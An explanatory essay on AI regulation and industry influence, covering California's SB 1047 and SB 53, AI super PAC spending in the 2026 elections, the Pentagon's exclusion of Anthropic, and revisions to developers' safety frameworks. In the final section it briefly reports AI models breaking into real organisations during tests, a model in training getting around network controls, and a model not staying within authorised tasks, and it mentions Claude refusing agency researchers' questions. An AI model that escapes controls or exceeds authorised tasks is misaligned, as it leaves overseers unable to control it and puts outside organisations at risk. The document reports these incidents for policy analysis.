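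The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Opposition grew over the summer, with OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigning against it. In August, OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks instead. Several of California's Democrats in Congress, who had no obvious commercial stake, also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

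Anthropic asked for amendments in July, and legislators made many of them in August. They dropped the new agency and the perjury clause, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". They also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain.

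Both chambers passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise on a replacement. In their June 2025 report, they recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and independent assessment. Wiener drew on their work for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

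| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with redactions | Write, follow and publish one, with redactions |
| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
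| Shutdown | Be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control | None |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

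The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing. However, SB 53 added the regular summaries of risks from models used internally.

Applying Carpenter's test to this history requires a standard of public interest. If the public needs developers to keep dangerous models off the market, SB 1047 came closer to meeting the standard because it made release conditional on reasonable care. But officials in 2024 had little experience judging what care was reasonable, and a state might learn more by first making developers publish their plans. Both standards are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the public lost anything.

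Policy moved toward what the companies wanted. The new law left out the duty of care, shutdown requirement and audit that SB 1047 would have required. It still added oversight, because California had no frontier AI law in force in 2024.

The companies worked hard to stop SB 1047, but it is harder to show that they caused the veto. Newsom's stated reason doesn't settle the question, because he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet later signed a law with the same compute threshold and a revenue test that excludes even more developers. The two bills differed most in how much they required of developers. Shortly before the veto, Newsom worried publicly about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, which was one of the opponents' main arguments. He may have been persuaded by the companies, by the academics and members of Congress who agreed with them, or by his own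 view of California's economy.

The veto therefore isn't enough to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss also require a consistent or repeated pattern, but the veto was a single decision, and Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. The August amendments show a much clearer link between a company's request and a change in the bill's text. It is less clear whether they harmed the public, although of the changes, the limits on the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred are the hardest to defend on safety grounds.

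The removal of SB 53's audit requirement may be another case of weak capture. An earlier draft required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators cut this provision before the final vote. Newsom's own advisers had recommended independent assessment, and Illinois enacted an audit duty a year later, which suggests the idea was workable. Proving capture would still require evidence of who asked for the removal and why legislators agreed.

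### Money in the 2026 elections

The fight over state laws then moved into elections for Congress. American companies and individuals can give unlimited amounts to a "super PAC", a committee that can also spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. By September 2026, AI developers and a small number of executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

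AI investors, executives and companies have given to two opposing political networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has support from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

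Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network on the condition that the money not go toward elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026; Libnanews, *Democratic primacy of 2028*). That condition may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and advertising about policy, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. The nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

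| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending, as reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two spending figures add up to $117 million, but the tracker Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million from AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals probably differ because they include different things. By mid-October, Leading the Future's central committee had paid out $52 million, including $47 million to other committees. Adding those transfers to the advertising they paid for would count the same money twice.

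Leading the Future won 85% of its races if the undecided ones count as losses, and Public First won 59%. This gap doesn't show that Leading the Future's money was more effective, because a committee can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates the problem with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose strategy the AI networks copied. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

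Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of the networks' money went to primaries, in which each party chooses its candidate. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Primaries are a sensible target in districts where one party always wins, because the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress.

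The most expensive contest was the June primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Groups that favoured AI safety spent $15 million to $19 million supporting him, depending on which committees are counted. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

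Leading the Future had removed a prominent opponent without gaining an ally. Its campaign may still have frightened other legislators, which a success rate would not measure. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, called it an attempt to "intimidate" lawmakers out of acting on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If so, it did not work everywhere, since Illinois enacted its audit law eight months after Leading the Future first made Bores a target.

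In November, committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, in an election that generally favoured Democrats, so it would be a mistake to attribute every result to a candidate's position on AI.

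Some of the industry's donors had already reconsidered their giving. Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million in September. According to Encode AI, Public First co-founder Brad Carson claimed that pressure from his network had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had an interest in saying so, and OpenAI may simply have disliked the publicity.

The two rival networks complicate Stigler's theory, in which an industry acts together against an unorganised public. Here, wealthy donors with ties to the industry paid for both sides. Legislators therefore heard a well-funded case for stricter rules, which the public probably could not have organised. But Public First's donors are not the public, and on questions where both networks agree, such as whether companies should build much more powerful AI at all, people who disagree have far less funding. Guardrails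 Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, had nearly $400,000 in the bank in July.

### Whether safety rules protect large laboratories

Anthropic's support for regulation also raises Stigler's original suspicion that companies seek regulation for their own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation in 2023 against the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On this view, large laboratories exaggerate the danger of AI to get safety rules that their cheaper and open-weight rivals can't afford to follow.

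Fixed costs make plausible the accusation that large AI developers support regulation to keep out smaller competitors. If a rule requires each developer to spend $10 million a year on testing, documents and lawyers, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million. The large company might gladly pay to keep the small one out of the market, even if the tests found nothing. It may also have helped officials decide which tests to require, and would naturally have suggested the ones it already ran.

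Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies, and that SB 53 largely does so through its $500 million revenue threshold. The developer earning $50 million would therefore avoid most of the cost. The threshold addresses much of the complaint that the law protects incumbents, although it leaves a loophole for companies with little revenue. But a company just above the threshold would still pay 2% of its revenue in this example, twenty times the share that the $10 billion company pays.

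The large laboratories' behaviour is also evidence against the accusation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if it had been a useful barrier to competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is generally critical of centralised regulation, concludes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It predicts at least as much pressure from other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, who may want a regulator to protect their work from AI.

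Licensing would threaten competition more than the three laws that states have passed, none of which requires a licence. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. An agency with that power could stop a new company from entering the market, and it would probably need the existing laboratories' help to judge the company's application.

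Open-weight developers have a separate complaint, which a revenue exemption doesn't resolve. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or stop other people from removing the safeguards. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but its duty of care could still have covered harm that others caused with modified versions. That would have been harder on Meta, which published its models' weights, than on OpenAI, which mostly sold access to models on its own computers. Whether the heavier burden is justified or protectionist depends on whether publishing the weights makes serious harm more likely. Finding out requires testing what people can do with the modified models, whatever the motives of the companies that asked for the rule.

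## Governments' economic dependence on AI companies

If officials need a company to keep investing, the company can influence the government without lobbying it or donating to anyone's campaign. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide where to build, what to produce and how many people to employ. A government can forbid things, but it can't easily order a company to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. When investment falls, people lose their jobs, tax revenue shrinks and voters blame whoever is in office. Officials know this, so they avoid measures that might frighten investors, even when no investor has complained. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business, and political scientists also call it structural power.

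Suppose a governor is considering a mandatory safety test while a developer chooses a site for a $10 billion data centre. If the governor thinks the test would raise the chance of losing the data centre from 20% to 30%, the expected loss of investment rises by $1 billion. The governor may drop the test without the developer ever mentioning it. A researcher who looked for meetings, letters or donations would then find no evidence of the developer's influence. The governor may also have misjudged the developer, which might care far more about cheap electricity than about the test.

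Business loses more often than its structural power alone would predict. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) attributes some of the variation to public attention, finding that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The book compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Voters rarely follow this subject, so parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of it and organised managers got the rules they wanted. The managers relied much more on their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference than on donations. Culpepper contrasts this with executive pay, which does anger voters.

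The political scientist Mark A. Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. This suggests that AI companies will have more trouble getting their way after an event like the attack on Hugging Face than in a discussion of how many days an evaluator gets with a model.

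### How large the dependence is

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That is more than 2% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, although the companies spend part of the money abroad and Amazon's share also pays for warehouses.

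Economists disagree about how much of American growth comes from spending on AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up 4% of the economy. That category includes much that is unrelated to AI. Furman also thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow, perhaps enough to replace about half of the lost growth.

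Ignoring imports also overstates how much AI spending adds to the economy. If the whole $315 billion increase in planned spending for 2026 took place in the United States, it would equal about 1% of a $30 trillion economy. But if 60% of it paid for chips and servers made abroad, the direct contribution would be only about 0.4%, because imports don't count toward domestic production. A politician who relies on the larger figure will overestimate the economic harm of slowing the industry.

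Savers are exposed to AI companies through the stock market. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Index funds have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track, and many Americans hold such funds in their 401(k) retirement accounts, as Revell (2026) points out in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* gives two estimates of these purchases. The bank Berenberg's is more than $19 billion in the first month, and the other is 29% of the shares sold, which would be about $24 billion at the offer price.

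Most savers still have little exposure to Anthropic because only about 6% of its shares trade publicly and most indexes count only those. The company can't join the S&P 500 for at least a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*. If an index covers shares worth $60 trillion, a retirement account with $100,000 in that index holds about $150 of Anthropic now and would hold about $2,500 if all the company's shares traded publicly. A safety order that cut the share price by a fifth would cost this saver about $30 now, or about $500 if all the shares traded.

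Savers have much more money in the large technology companies, which made up about a third of the S&P 500's value in late 2025. These companies also sell advertising, phones and office software, so nobody can say exactly how much of that value depends on AI.

### The government as customer

A government that buys AI has its own interest in what the models are allowed to do. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough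 for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to force it to comply. The first option would treat the company as a danger to national security, even though the second would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

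Anthropic risked losing much more than the contract itself. It gave a federal appeals court evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Two courts have since disagreed about the exclusion. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold an exclusion under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person". The majority in Washington also found that Hegseth had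 acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of anything the company had said.

The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved such problems. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) judged a rehearing likely.

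There is a good democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Unlike a president, a chief executive can't be removed by voters. But the government was using its buying power to remove limits on its own conduct, and a customer that wants as few restrictions as possible is poorly placed to judge which ones are needed for safety. If a developer can lose its federal business over public criticism, as the California court found, other developers may also keep their warnings to themselves.

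The exclusion did not end the government's use of Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the company's Mythos model by around April. In December, Anthropic opened a later version to vetted cybersecurity teams across the US public sector. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an earlier trial had found at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, though Anthropic didn't say how serious they were or how many had been fixed.

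The Pentagon's other suppliers did not all accept unlimited use either. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the protections OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater".

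### The government as promoter

Governments also promote the industry they supervise. Developers want help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets, and officials want a strong national industry. In June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public ownership of shares in leading AI laboratories, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

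Suppose a government owns 5% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, and its safety office considers an order that would cut the company's value by 10%. The government would lose $7.5 billion, far more than any fine under the state laws could bring in. It would also lose as a shareholder if an accident halved the company's value, so the order would benefit shareholders if it lowered the chance of such an accident by more than 20 percentage points. But if the accident would also do $750 billion of damage to everyone else, the order would benefit society as a whole if it lowered the chance by more than 10 points. An official who considered only the value of the government's shares would therefore reject orders that lower the chance by between 10 and 20 points, even though the public would be better off with them.

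The American testing body also has a promotional task. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department kept the office's job of testing models for national security risks and added the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. One office can do both, but its staff may hesitate to publish a finding that foreign regulators could use against an American company.

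### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, is a well-known case of an agency with conflicting tasks. From 1982 it leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from the leases and oversaw the safety of offshore drilling. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

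A national commission appointed by President Obama published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011. It blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, and traced these to management failures across the industry. It also found that the agency had been unable to oversee the industry effectively. Drilling had moved into deeper and more dangerous water while the agency's budget and expertise failed to keep up. The agency paid too little to attract enough experienced engineers. Former directors told the commission that they had spent most of their time on revenue questions, at the expense of safety.

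As early as 1991, the agency had considered requiring companies to have safety management systems. The industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the government made these systems compulsory only after the disaster.

In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over handling the revenue that October. A year later the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety. The commission wanted the safety regulator to have more independence from political influence than this arrangement gave it.

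The conflict of interest only partly explains the failure, since an agency with only one task would still have struggled with too few engineers. But revenue made the shortage easier to tolerate, because the money kept arriving while the risk grew unnoticed. No American agency collects royalties from AI developers, but a government that owned shares in them would have a similar conflict of interest.

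### Evaluators that need the developer's permission

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has no legal power to demand access to a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given it the pre-release access they had promised at a summit the previous November. Access later improved, and by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

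CAISI also depends on agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and xAI, Google and Microsoft followed later. The Cairo Review notes that the Commerce Department soon took down the page announcing the later agreements. The federal order of June 2026 left testing voluntary.

A developer that grants access can still decide which version the evaluators see, how long they have, and whether they can test it with its safeguards switched off. If a full set of tests takes 20 days and the evaluators get five, they have to leave out most of the testing. They may also soften a critical report to keep their access to the next model. Such softening would be hard to detect, and there is no good evidence of how often it happens.

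Governments also depend on AI companies for staff and computing. The British institute hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind because few other people had the necessary experience, and those companies can hire them back by paying much more than a government can. The institute is less dependent for computing because it has priority access to public supercomputers. But these can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over its weights, so evaluators usually test such models on the developer's systems. Evaluators don't need the developer's systems or permission to test open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek that CAISI tested in 2025.

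Voluntary testing can still find serious faults. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent product, which together could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to invite this kind of testing, because they get expert help and can repair faults before customers notice, but they have less reason to invite a test that might delay a release by months.

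### When dependence helps oversight

A government that relies on AI has more to lose from an accident, which gives the country a strong reason to invest in safety. The Deepwater Horizon disaster, for example, led to a halt in deepwater drilling that lasted until October 2010, so even an agency that cared only about revenue should have wanted to prevent the accident. A country's current leaders have a weaker reason to invest in safety, because revenue comes in every year and disasters are rare. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, an official who serves four years has a 92% chance of leaving before one happens.

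Buying AI models also gives governments power over developers. According to the California court, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, which is more than SB 53 lets California do. A government could require good test results for every purchase without passing a law, though a developer that didn't want the government's business could ignore the requirement.

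Each side's power depends on its alternatives. During the 2008 financial crisis, American officials pressed a healthy bank to accept government capital by warning that its regulator would declare it short of funds. British officials couldn't do the same to HSBC, which refused to join their rescue plan and threatened to sue. Good Authority, a political science site, attributes the difference to HSBC's position as a global bank that could withstand a dispute with its home regulators. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because he had other suppliers. If only one company could find the flaws in the government's software, officials would have much more difficulty carrying out such a threat, whether they wanted fewer safety limits or more.

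## Laws that enforce companies' own safety policies

Officials who depend on developers for their knowledge of AI can let them write the detailed safety rules, as California has done. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. But the developer can also rewrite the framework, so competition could lower the legal standard without any change to the law.

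### How California's law works

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics on which the developer must describe its approach. They include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks from models used inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define that term.

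The law specifies which topics developers must cover but sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could cover the use of outside assessors, for example, by writing that it would consult them whenever it found this useful. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), contained the audit requirement that legislators later cut and would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail".

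Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for 20 days. A rival announces a release, and the developer wants to cut the testing to five days. If it earns $10 billion a year and each day of delay costs it 1% of its daily revenue, the other 15 days would cost about $4 million. Releasing the model early would break the framework and risk a fine of up to $1 million, so even an open breach might be profitable. But the developer can avoid the fine by first changing "20" to "5" in the framework and publishing a reason, such as that its tests have become faster. The reason must not be materially false or misleading, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone. After the change, the attorney general can enforce only the five-day commitment.

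The 30-day deadline for publishing amendments also means that a developer could release a model before disclosing a change to its framework. For example, it could amend the framework on 1 March, release the model on 10 March and publish the amendment on 31 March. No court has decided whether an unpublished amendment would protect the developer from a fine. However, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, so a careful reader might notice the shorter test.

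Companies can also lower the standard together. One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and that consensus changes if several companies cut their testing.

This design gives developers the flexibility that supporters of light rules want, and they can strengthen their frameworks as quickly as they can weaken them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. The law does prevent that, but it still allows companies to drop their commitments openly.

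### Minimum content in New York and the EU

New York's original RAISE bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own policy allowed. The 2026 amendments replaced this ban with California's approach. New York mainly adds duties to inform the state. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file its disclosure statement or leaves false information in it uncorrected. The Department of Financial Services might use its rule-making power to set minimum content for developers' safety frameworks without a new statute.

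The EU sets more of the requirements itself. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their riskiest models and reduce the risks, and a company can't remove these duties by editing its own framework. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must cover four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. They must define levels of risk, decide which they would accept, and hold back any model that exceeds the accepted levels. They must also give their frameworks to the European Commission. Each company still decides how much risk to accept, but it must decide before it knows how its next model will perform.

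The EU code has already affected which risks one developer covers. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. That framework includes harmful manipulation again, though OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

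### Separate voluntary and legal policies

OpenAI therefore has one policy for the law and another for its own purposes. So does Anthropic, which offers its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Changing a voluntary policy doesn't automatically lower the legal standard, so a researcher would have to compare successive versions of the compliance documents to show that competition has lowered it.

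When a law enforces only some of a company's safety commitments, the company has a reason to keep its ambitious ones where no regulator can enforce them. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it decides what is acceptable and says only that it "may" ask outside experts for advice. An attorney general would struggle to prove a breach of terms like these.

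Voluntary policies may still have some legal force. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore be breaking the law.

### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company then accepted that it would have to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.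 Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a narrower one. The table uses the July 2026 wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards; otherwise consider a pause |
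| Safeguards for future models | Set in advance for each safety level | Company plans and goals, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews | Public report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | Advice from external experts | Full review if a "highly capable" model's public report has significant redactions, or if a trust that oversees the company asks for one |

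The new commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Even then, the commitment to delay while in the lead ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is.

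Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of such a requirement, it cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

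Critics accept much of this account but still object. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, praised the company for openly admitting the change but concluded that it was "basically giving up on hard commitments". A policy that ties a company's restraint to its lead over competitors offers the least protection when the race is closest. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

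The two sides also disagree about how binding the old policy was. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version by an author not writing for the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The old pledge probably restrained the company mainly because breaking it would have been embarrassing, and version 3.0 removed most of that restraint.

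Earlier revisions are harder to judge. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because three months had left teams too little time to improve their tests. In May 2025, it stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at its third safety level. The company argued that the dangers at that level came from people misusing the model through its ordinary interface. That may be true, but Anthropic first applied the level to a model that same month, so it relaxed the requirement just before it would have had to meet it.

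### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

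The last condition is weak when the competitor is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's block 60%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% and still meet the condition. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. It might reason that lowering its safeguards adds little risk because anyone its model refuses could use the competitor's. If the competitor has a similar clause, each company's reductions could justify further reductions by the other. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the whole framework not "much of a commitment" because it was vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

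The April 2025 wording still appears to be current. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version on 1 September, and its safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November include no new version. The Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California can enforce, has no clause about competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

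If competition always pushed developers toward less caution, neither company should have stopped work voluntarily in 2026. Both did, several times.

| When | What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security controls | Tests suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks |
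| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training for models near release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face and the findings about Astra |
| August | Anthropic: cyber evaluations by outside testers, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests |
| Late September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training had got around network controls |
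| Late September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

OpenAI also accepted a continuing computing overhead of about 20% for its new monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

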